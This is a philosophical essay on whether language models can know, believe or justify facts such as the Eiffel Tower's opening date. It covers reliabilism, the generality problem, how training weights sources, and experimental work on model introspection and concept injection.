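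In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) argue that attributing beliefs to a language model is a *category mistake*, which means describing something in terms that don't apply to that kind of thing, such as asking what colour the number seven is. They hold that believing something means taking a mental stance towards it, and that machines have no mental states. They also deny that a model's step-by-step explanations justify its answers, because these explanations outline how an answer came about without showing that it is correct. They suggest a separate word, "knowledgeS", for what models do have.

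This argument is less decisive than it sounds. Krzanowski and Lipińska mostly assume that machines lack mental states, which is a large part of what is in dispute. They also limit themselves to the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. They remark that reliabilism "opens the door" to knowledge in machines, but they set such theories aside without arguing against them.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson raise a different objection in *LLMs don't know anything*. They argue that talking about what models know treats them as agents, when they are only models. A street map of Paris contains a lot of information about the city, but nobody thinks the map knows how to get around. This comparison is harder to accept now that language models carry out long tasks with tools as well as producing text.

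The question of justification requires only a modest notion of belief. If a stable state in the model leads it to answer "1889" and to plan a centenary exhibition for 1989, we can ask whether that state was formed in a way that makes it worth relying on. Someone who reserves "belief" for conscious minds can ask the same question without using the word.

### Instrumental and reflective knowledge

Goddu and colleagues were replying to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who had proposed that language models have *instrumental knowledge*, a kind of knowledge defined by what its holder can do. Yildirim and Paul take suitable answers as evidence that a model has inferred the structure of a task, and this structure may reflect causes and objects in the real world. They distinguish instrumental knowledge from the "worldly" knowledge people have, which models may or may not share. Paul later wrote about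 *instrumental belief* too, in the Journal of Neuroscience in January 2026.

A reliabilist could say that a model has instrumental knowledge that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 if it has an instrumental belief that the tower opened then, the belief is true, and a reliable process produced it. The model would not need to know the belief's source. Paul accepts that models are reliable in some contexts and not in others, so the same model might know when the tower opened but be right about the date of an obscure chapel without knowing it.

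Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, grants that models can be reliable but argues that reliability is not enough. Following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, Hila distinguishes *animal knowledge*, which comes from a reliable process, from *reflective knowledge*, which also requires the holder to have access to the reasons for the belief and to be aware that the process behind it is reliable. Hila's example is the existence of transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to compare infinite collections. A student can believe that these numbers exist because mathematicians accept it, or she can work through the proof. Both routes are reliable, but only the proof gives her reflective justification.

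According to Hila, a model is always in the position of the student who hasn't read the proof. It passes on what people have already reasoned out, and Hila writes that such systems "do not know why they know." Its reliability also comes from those people, so if developers train it on bad data, it will reproduce the errors without detecting them.

The example of the proof is out of date, because models can now write original proofs that pass computer proof checkers. A model that derives a theorem line by line has the kind of reasons for it that Hila describes. But a model can't derive the date 1889 this way. It has only what training left in its weights, so Hila's argument still applies to the kind of belief at issue here.

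Hila also uses two different standards. By the definition above, reflective knowledge requires awareness that one's belief-forming process is reliable. Later, Hila asks that a model can represent to itself the conditions under which it learned, with "internal reflective access" to its own representations. People don't meet the second, stricter standard. Sally can't inspect the changes in her brain that preserve her belief about broccoli, and a commuter who trusts a bridge has usually never seen the engineers' calculations. Hila accepts that people must take most of what they know from others, provided they keep evaluating their sources. So the model would differ from the commuter in an important way only if it couldn't judge how reliable its own information is.

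Researchers disagree about which of these standards knowledge requires. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists. They asked them to rate five definitions of knowledge from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement), and then asked whether language models know anything.

The most popular definition among philosophers was that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, meaning roughly that the knower reaches the truth because they aim at it. It received a 4 or 5 from 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. Justified true belief had the support of 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. The two groups differed more over whether true belief is enough, with 52% of computer scientists agreeing and 49% of philosophers disagreeing. Most philosophers (60%) also rejected defining knowledge as any belief that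 helps one make correct predictions, although Fierro and colleagues think this definition is closest to how AI researchers test models in practice.

On the questions about models, the remaining participants were undecided or thought the question unclear:

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
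| Could they know things in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

Only 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know things, which suggests that their doubts were not simply about machines, though "non-human entities" could include animals. But the participants were judging the models of 2024, and the survey didn't offer a plainly reliabilist definition. A philosopher who answered "no" might have thought that models were unreliable, or that reliability was irrelevant.

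### Norman and Truetemp

Two thought experiments separate these possibilities by making the process perfectly reliable. Laurence BonJour published the first in 1980. Norman is a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable for certain subjects under normal conditions. He has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no other evidence about where the President is. BonJour thinks Norman is being irrational, because from Norman's own point of view the belief is true only by accident, and the reliability of a power he has no reason to believe in can't change that.

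In a 1990 example by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and causes him to have the corresponding thoughts. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and he is right. Lehrer says that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea why his thought should be correct.

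If these verdicts are right, a reliable process is not enough. Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman argued that Norman should have distrusted his belief, because he ought to have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would have noticed some sign of it by now. A reliabilist can then accept that the belief is unjustified, because Norman ignored a defeater. Jack Lyons, in a 2009 book on perception, proposed that beliefs which don't rest on other beliefs are justified only if they come from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints, which excludes a device that a surgeon installed last week.

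The verdicts may also be less firm than philosophers assumed. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported in 2008 that people were more willing to say that a man like Truetemp had knowledge just after reading about someone's lucky guess, and less willing just after reading about a clear case of knowledge. This is a reason not to rest the whole case against reliabilism on how BonJour's and Lehrer's examples strike us, though it doesn't show that either philosopher is wrong.

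A model that answers "1889" from its weights resembles Norman in the way that matters to BonJour, because it produces the answer with nothing in its context to support it. It is more like Truetemp in that someone else built the mechanism that produces its answers. A chatbot that has a search tool but never uses it would also resemble Truetemp, who never checks a thermometer.

The model also differs from Norman and Truetemp, mostly in its favor. Norman's belief about the President is isolated, whereas the model can connect 1889 with the world's fair for which Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower, and with the centenary of the French Revolution that the fair marked. Agreement among these beliefs gives the date some support, though less than it appears to if the model learned them all from the same pages. The model also does better than Truetemp on Lyons's theory, because its recall developed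 gradually through learning within a fixed network design. Lyons was writing about animals and people, however, so whether a network design can stand in for inborn constraints is open to interpretation.

The biggest difference is that a model can have general information about itself. Norman has never heard of reliable clairvoyants, and Truetemp doesn't know about the device. But a current chatbot can explain that it is a language model, that its developers trained it on a large amount of text, and that models of its kind are usually right about famous landmarks and often wrong about obscure ones.

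Suppose a research team had tested Norman for years and told him that he is right 95% of the time about where heads of state are and 40% of the time about where anyone else is. When he next found himself believing that the President was in New York, he would have a good reason to trust the belief, even without knowing how his power works. Feldman and Conee could consider him justified for the same reason as Sally, who knows her memory for such things is generally good. He would also come close to reflective knowledge as Hila defines it, though he would not meet the stricter requirement of access to the process.

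The same information can count against a belief. If the tested Norman believed that his dentist was in Lisbon, the 40% figure would be a reason to doubt it. Likewise, a model that has learned from its training text that language models invent details about obscure places has a defeater for its belief about the chapel. If it still states the date with full confidence, it is less reasonable than the original Norman, who had no such warning. The model's justification then depends on whether its information about itself is correct and whether that information affects what it does. If a chatbot recites a sentence about the limits of language models when asked, but the sentence makes no difference to its other answers, it would do little to justify them.

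### Which process has to be reliable

The researchers who tested Norman gave him two accuracy figures, one for his beliefs about heads of state and one for his beliefs about everyone else. They could have used a single figure for all his clairvoyant beliefs, or a separate one for beliefs about Presidents formed on weekdays. The process behind any belief fits many descriptions, some broad and some narrow, and the types of process they describe can differ in how often they produce true beliefs. Reliabilists have to explain which description determines whether the belief is justified. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman named this the *generality problem* and argued in 1998 that nobody had solved it.

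For the chatbot, the broadest description is "predicting text". It is hard to give this process a rate of truth, because it also continues novels, jokes and deliberate lies. A narrower description is "answering a factual question from parametric knowledge", which one could divide into "recalling an often-repeated claim" and "recalling a claim seen once". The word "claim" is necessary here, because "recalling an often-repeated fact" would cover only true beliefs by definition. Some often-repeated claims are false, such as the claim that humans use only a tenth of their brains.

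Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is right about 97% of often-repeated claims and 35% of claims it saw once, and that a process must be right at least 90% of the time to justify a belief. If users ask 600 questions about often-repeated claims and 400 about claims it saw once, it answers 582 + 140 = 722 of the 1,000 correctly. Its belief about the Eiffel Tower is then justified if the relevant process is recalling an often-repeated claim, which is right 97% of the time, but unjustified if the process is answering factual questions, which is right 72% of the time.

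Suppose the users are tourists, and 950 of their 1,000 questions are about often-repeated claims. The overall rate rises to (950 × 0.97 + 50 × 0.35) / 1,000, or about 94%. Under the broader description, even a date for an obscure chapel that appeared on one web page in the training data is now justified, because other people asked easier questions. That can't be right, so the broader description seems wrong.

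Narrowing the description creates a different problem. "Recalling the year in which the Eiffel Tower opened" is a process that, for this model, always gives the right answer. If reliabilists can describe processes this narrowly, every true belief that a model gives consistently counts as justified and every false one as unjustified, so justification is no longer distinct from truth.

Philosophers have tried to find a principled stopping point. Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant process is always believing a certain thing on the basis of certain evidence. This works well for someone who judges from dark clouds that it will rain, but it gives little guidance about the chatbot, or about Sally a year later, because in those cases the evidence is missing.

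James Beebe suggested in 2004 starting with all beliefs produced by the same kind of system using the same procedure to solve the same kind of problem, then dividing them only by factors that affect how often they are true. For a language model, this would explain why the number of times a claim appeared in training matters and the day of the week doesn't. But the wording of the question, its subject and the agreement among the training texts also affect how often the model's beliefs are true. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson argued in 2013 that a procedure like Beebe's either gives no definite answer or keeps dividing until each group contains only true beliefs or only false ones.

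Researchers can examine a model's computation directly, which they cannot do with a person's. Fierro and colleagues note that work on the inner mechanisms of models might distinguish recalling a fact from guessing it. If a model used different mechanisms to answer a question about a landmark and a question about a chapel, that would be a reason to count them as different processes, whatever verdict anyone preferred. Finding a single mechanism that worked better on claims repeated more often in training would be less help in deciding whether to count them as different processes.

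Reliabilism faces this problem with human memory as well as with machines. In practice, someone deciding whether to rely on an answer can use the narrowest group of similar answers for which there is a good record. But that choice depends on which records people happen to have kept, whereas Goldman wanted justification to depend on the process itself. Paul's concession that models are reliable only in some contexts is therefore sensible but incomplete until someone explains how to draw the boundaries of a context.

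### Whether training favours good sources

Often-repeated claims are likely to be true only if the people repeating them are mostly right, just as Sally's good memory helps her only if what she read was true. A model's beliefs would be more reliable if its training gave more weight to trustworthy texts.

Some of that selection happens before training starts. Herrmann and Levinstein describe developers as training a model on the high-quality part of the internet several times over. In that case the developers are choosing sources for the model, much as a parent might keep a newspaper in the house but not a tabloid.

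A model can also learn during training to take in more from one source than from another. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with a model of 2.8 billion weights. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training texts included questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do? Queen", and separate definitions that linked an alias to a name. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with one tag always matched the questions and answers, and definitions with the other never did, so the tags behaved like a reliable and an unreliable source.

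In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but without questions and answers. When they then asked it about the new aliases, it did better on those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag, so it had learned more from the source that had been right before. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning* because the model learned how to learn without any part of the training procedure being designed to teach it that. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models.

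Gradient alignment is probably part of the explanation. In the first stage, learning a correct definition helps the model answer questions about that alias, so training can align the gradients from definitions with those from questions. The researchers found that gradients from new definitions were also better aligned with those from the matching questions when the definitions had the reliable tag. An update on such a definition would then also improve the model's answers. The researchers don't claim to have a full explanation.

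The model could also rely too much on a source. In another version of the experiment, the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag was wrong 95% of the time. The model then learned false definitions with the good tag more strongly than true ones with the bad tag. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference.

These were toy data, and the result was sensitive to details. The effect disappeared when the alias came after the name it stood for. On one test, new definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in models, points out that ordinary training text rarely has such clear labels, so a model that learns to distinguish its sources must do so mainly by style. Style can mislead, because a well-written hoax can read like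 an encyclopaedia.

Explicit warnings that a training document is false seem to do little to stop a model from believing it. *Negation Neglect* describes models that fail to learn negations in their training text. In informal experiments inspired by that work, gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, trained a model on false documents with various introductions. A plain statement that the document was false had little effect. The model believed the false claims significantly less if the introduction attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert deny its claims. These framings may work better because they resemble the way doubtful claims appear in ordinary text.

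Models prefer some sources to others when they can read the sources' names. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible information could reverse the preference. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) examines models that process both images and text. It finds that their credibility estimates for eight news outlets correlate with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a controversial website.

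Neither result shows that a model gave better sources more weight during training. A person can know that tabloids are unreliable and still have picked up many of her beliefs from them. The effect of repetition is the more worrying result for parametric knowledge, because a rumour repeated on a thousand blogs may well affect the weights more than one careful correction.

Even if training favours a good source, the model may be unable to identify afterwards which beliefs came from it. Fierro and colleagues suggest testing for knowledge through intellectual virtue by tracing an answer to its training text and probing whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried a similar probe on their model while it answered questions about the aliases. The probe could not identify which tag a definition had carried when the definitions followed their standard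 order of tag, alias, name. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag. A simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but in the standard version the model had learned more from the reliable source without keeping any record of the source that the probe could find. Sally is in much the same position if she chose the newspaper over the tabloid because she knew it was better, and a year later remembers only that broccoli is good for her.

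## What introspection is and how much of it models have

A model that has no record of where a belief came from might still learn something about the belief by examining itself. *Introspection* means learning about one's own current mental or internal states in a way not open to outside observers. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to watch you or ask. If language models have a similar ability, their self-reports could give us information about their beliefs that nobody can work out from their other answers. Researchers have tested for this ability in several ways, and whether they find it depends partly on how they define introspection.

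### The lightweight definition and its critics

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately undemanding, "lightweight" definition of introspection. A model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model that helped cause the report. In one test of this definition, they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini could not have done this, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

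Their positive example concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a low temperature it mostly picks the most likely words, and at a high temperature its writing becomes more varied and eventually strange. Developers can choose the temperature for each request, so a model can't have learned the current value in training. Comșa and Shanahan told Gemini about this setting and asked whether it was high or low. When it was low, Gemini reasoned that its recent answers had been consistent and focused, and correctly concluded that the temperature was low. When it was high, Gemini got the question wrong, though it could succeed after writing more text to judge from. In the successful cases the temperature had affected the text and the text had affected the answer, so Gemini's reports meet the lightweight definition.

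Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. She reads it and correctly says that she has a fever. Her fever caused the reading, which caused her report, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection requires *privileged self-access*, meaning that a system can learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The system can still make mistakes, as long as such outsiders make more.

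They then tested whether models have privileged self-access to their temperature. They asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write a factual, crazy or ordinary sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real temperature was, the models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. They were no better at judging their own sentences than at judging another model's, and no better than chance overall. This is good evidence against Comșa and Shanahan's example, but little evidence about other internal states. Temperature is applied only at the last step, after the network's computation, so the network can infer it only from the words already chosen.

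Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, also thinks the lightweight account leaves out what is distinctive about introspection. She imagines asking someone to write a paragraph about elephants and then work out from the text whether they were anxious or confident while writing it. The writer may well get it right, but a stranger could reach the same verdict in the same way. In ordinary introspection, such as feeling hungry, you may be wrong about what you are feeling, but you can't sensibly wonder whether you are the one feeling it. Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. A model that judges its temperature from a piece of text lacks this immunity, because it would reach the same verdict if another model had written the text.

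Zakharova adds that the lightweight account counts ordinary self-regulation as introspection. A phone that dims its screen when its battery runs low monitors an internal state and acts on it, but nobody thinks it introspects. She also argues that current models have no lasting subject to do the introspecting. Each step of a conversation is processed separately, possibly in a different data centre, and only the written record connects the steps. She expects the reply that a subject might exist for a single answer, so her other objections don't depend on this one. Her objection about misidentification is convincing for temperature, but it wouldn't obviously apply to a model whose report drew directly on its own activations, because it would have no access to another model's activations.

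Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are much more optimistic. They hold that the usual arguments against machine introspection fail and that it has deep parallels with human introspection. They also suggest that models, because they are better at processing information and recognising patterns, could develop a more sophisticated theory of mind than people have and so become more reliable introspectors. This makes sense if introspection means applying to oneself the same understanding one applies to others, as several philosophers and psychologists think it does for humans. But a model with an excellent theory of how language models work would know as much about a similar model as about itself, so it could be very accurate about its own states without having privileged access to them.

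### Whether models predict themselves better than others do

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models know things about themselves that other models can't learn from watching them. One question gives the model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asks for the second letter of the continuation it would write. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer is "u", and it must answer without writing the continuation first.

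The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions of this kind about its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They then tested both on types of task that neither had been trained on. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

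The researchers also tested whether a model trained to predict itself has just memorised more facts about itself. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about its old behaviour.

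These were models from 2024, and the ability was narrow. Before the special training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they couldn't predict the length of their own responses or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

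Binder and colleagues suspect that the models used *self-simulation*. The network would work out "Fuji" without writing it, then pick out the second letter in the same pass through its layers. This would explain why the method failed for long responses, since a whole story doesn't fit in one pass. It would also mean that the model finds out what it would do by starting to do it. An outsider can find out with just as little computation by giving the model the unfinished sentence and reading the continuation. It is therefore unclear whether the result meets Song and colleagues' definition, though they cite it as evidence of privileged self-access.

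A model may also predict itself better than it predicts another model because the two models are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this in a study of 21 open models, none of which had special training in self-prediction. They measured which of two similar sentences a model gave a higher probability, which shows directly what it has learned about grammar. They also asked the model in words which sentence was better English. If the model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. For some models, the study included another that differed only in the random numbers that the developers used to start training.

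A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. The researchers found the same result when they asked which of two words better continued a sentence. The models did well on both the direct and the verbal tests, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the questions. Yet the two tests often disagreed on individual sentences, with agreement of only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

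The two studies don't contradict each other, because only Binder and colleagues trained their models to answer questions about themselves. Such training may be able to link what a model says about itself to information it already uses. Nothing in the grammar experiments suggests that this link forms without such training, at least in models of that generation.

### Putting a state into a model

A more direct approach is to create an internal state and see whether the model notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude, the model made by Lindsey's employer, Anthropic. To find a pattern for the concept of bread, for example, he recorded Claude's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, or *vector*. While Claude processed a different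 prompt, he added this vector to its activations at one of the network's layers:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

Lindsey told Claude that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey used the same prompt with and without an injection, so Claude couldn't work out the answer from the wording.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from something odd in its own reply. Lindsey also checked that injections didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no. In one failed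 trial he injected "ocean", and Claude denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Very strong injections made it incoherent. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because Claude had never seen such a task in training and had to notice the injection within a single pass.

Lindsey sets stricter requirements for introspection than Comșa and Shanahan. A report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and this dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state itself. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It might start with "I am thinking about" and add "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence would be true, but the model wouldn't have recognised anything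 about itself before finishing it. To answer whether it has an injected thought, the model must do more than say the word. Lindsey acknowledges that such an answer is only indirect evidence of an internal representation, and that the model may recognise only that something is unusual.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They counted detection and naming separately, leaving out garbled or irrelevant responses:

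| Model | Detected an injection, best layer | Named the right concept, best layer | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If a model had a blurred view of the concept, one would expect its wrong guesses to be close, perhaps "flour" when the concept was bread.

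Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is wrong but not what it is, and then make something up, much as psychologists have found people do when explaining their own behaviour. On this view, the correct answers come from the injection itself, which pushes a model towards talking about the concept. In support of this, they found that when they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to reply, it detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often at the middle and later layers. The timing of Qwen's answers also fits this explanation, since its wrong guesses appeared around the twelfth word of its reply and its correct ones later, on average between the fifteenth and forty-third word depending on the layer.

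Another experiment also separated detecting an injected concept from naming it. The researchers had the model say the concept word before they asked their question, such as "Bread." where it would normally have said "Ok." This improved the model's naming of the concept considerably more than its detection of the injection. When nothing was injected, saying the odd word never led the model to claim that it had detected an injection.

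The detection figures also need some correction, because an injection can make a model more likely to say yes. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 40 combinations of layer and strength. Injections pushed it towards "yes" just as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater. Lederman and Mahowald found little of this general bias in their larger models, but Qwen had a narrower one. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one layer where it did distinguish the two, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. These rates were below its detection rate at that layer, so the bias can't explain the whole effect. But the 53.9%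 figure probably overstates how often Qwen really noticed anything.

Models seem not to report some states that affect their behaviour. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state that changed what a model did. A probe could still read the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and the model could be trained to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported pain no more often than in matched control trials, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

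### What a model notices when it detects an injection

In Lindsey's experiment, Claude's state was unusual only in the trials where someone had altered its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a correct "yes" therefore doesn't show whether the model detected the alteration or only the unusual state. They added a third type of trial, "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. This can put the model in an unusual state without anyone directly altering its activations.

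Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's result when distinguishing injections from normal trials, but they also labelled many gaslight trials, in which someone had manipulated the text, as injections. When the models were given a separate answer for manipulated text, Llama performed close to chance, mostly answering that someone had altered its activations, and Qwen strongly favoured answering that nothing had happened. A general sense that something is odd would explain both models' earlier success.

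In an earlier, related test, Lindsey injected an unrelated word while Claude was reading a sentence. Claude could often name the word and still copy the sentence accurately, which makes it less likely that the injection simply made Claude think it had read the word. But copying a sentence is easier than saying whether a strange state came from the prompt or from an injection. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude model that Lindsey used, which might have done better.

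Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense. A model that decides whether a film review is positive uses its internal states, but its verdict is about the review. They say an introspective report requires *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as that an answer was a guess. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate without monitoring the activations as the model's own states. By this standard, the self-simulation in the experiment with Llama and GPT-4o shows privileged access but not introspection.

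This requirement is demanding, and not every theory of human introspection includes it. On some accounts, a person finds out whether she believes it will rain by asking herself whether it will rain, not by inspecting a belief. Singh and colleagues accept this and conclude only that nobody has yet shown that models have introspection in the strong sense, which leaves open whether they do.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. When a document says that the capital of France is Rome, the information in a model's context conflicts with the information in its weights. The original experiment measured how strongly a model represented each answer across its layers, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. For the strength of the correct answer, Llama 3 70B predicted the right group 46% of the time.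 Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the starting representations of "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them, and it was right 50% of the time. Llama could therefore have based its predictions on properties of the names, such as how common they are, without examining the state of its own beliefs.

Evidence about the mechanism addresses part of the criticism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects injections. When an injection disturbs the activations, some of the network's internal features become active and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". A single tendency to say yes can't explain this, because in many cases both a vector and its opposite triggered detection. Naming the concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later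 layers, as Lederman and Mahowald's results would suggest.

Macar and colleagues also found that Gemma's base version, which has only been pretrained, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without appeared when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. But some of the training after pretraining may hide this ability. When the researchers removed Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

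Singh and colleagues cite this work as a first step towards the kind of evidence they want. But a circuit that reacts to disturbances in many directions and switches off a default "no" sounds a lot like a general alarm, though it may have other uses. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers trained models to report internal signals and found that components that detect anomalies also helped report signals that arose without any injection. They leave open whether models have privileged access without such training.

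Even a very accurate report may require little self-examination. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, injected a strong vector into one of them, and asked which one they had altered. The model was right 89.6% of the time, where chance is 11.1%. But a simple probe could identify the altered sentence from the model's activations 99.1% of the time. The probe already reached 98.3% very early in pretraining, when the model still answered at chance, and it reached 37.2% even on a network with random weights. Such an injection is easy to detect, and a model that learns to detect it may be unable to report anything else about its own processing. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the injection six layers later.

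More recent evidence concerns states that arise in ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, Anthropic found a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word that the model may never write. Claude can report what these patterns contain and change them on request. The patterns also affect its answers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer to a question about the number of legs changed from eight to six. These findings are better evidence than experiments with strong artificial injections that a model can report something it is using.

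When the researchers suppressed these patterns in the same work, Claude could no longer draw conclusions in several steps, but it could still answer simple factual questions. A model may therefore recall that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 largely through processing it cannot report on.

### Present states and past causes

All of these experiments concern the model's present state, whereas where a belief came from is a question about the past. Lindsey asks Claude about a vector currently in its activations, and Binder and colleagues ask Llama what its current weights would lead it to write. Comșa and Shanahan quote another definition of introspection, by François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, which refers specifically to a system's "current mental states". Singh and colleagues note in a footnote that a genuine self-monitor could represent the content of its states without knowing their provenance.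 They are discussing whether a state came from the prompt or from an injection, but the same applies to training. A model could know exactly how confident it is that the tower opened in 1889 and have no idea where it learned the date.

How models are built also sets a more basic limit on what introspection can reveal about the past, regardless of the results of these experiments.

Suppose developers download the Britannica article on the Eiffel Tower from the publisher's website, remove the web address and page layout, and train a model on the remaining text. In another training run, they get the article from a website that copied it word for word without giving credit. Everything else is the same, including the other texts, their order, the starting weights and every random choice. The training software receives the same tokens in both runs, so it makes the same updates. The resulting models,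 which we can call the Britannica model and the copy model, therefore have identical weights, even though they learned the date from different websites.

A model's answer depends on its weights, the text in its context, and the random numbers it uses to choose words. If θ stands for the weights, x for the context and r for the random numbers, then

answer = f(θ, x, r)

Training history enters this formula only through θ. The two models have the same θ, so they respond to every prompt with the same probabilities. Rewording the prompt therefore can't reveal which history a model had. Asking the model to introspect can't either, because its activations also depend only on θ, x and r. The copy model would find anything that the Britannica model could find by examining itself.

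Suppose we ask each model which of the two websites its developers used, and each has to choose one. If the Britannica model says "Britannica" with probability q, so does the copy model. The Britannica model is then right with probability q and the copy model with probability 1 − q. Their average accuracy is

(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1/2

which is what they would get by tossing a coin. One of them may always be right, but only because it would have given the same answer if the other website had been the source. The only way to do better is to add something to the context. If the developers show each model its own training log, the models can read the correct answer, but they have then learned it from a document and not by introspection.

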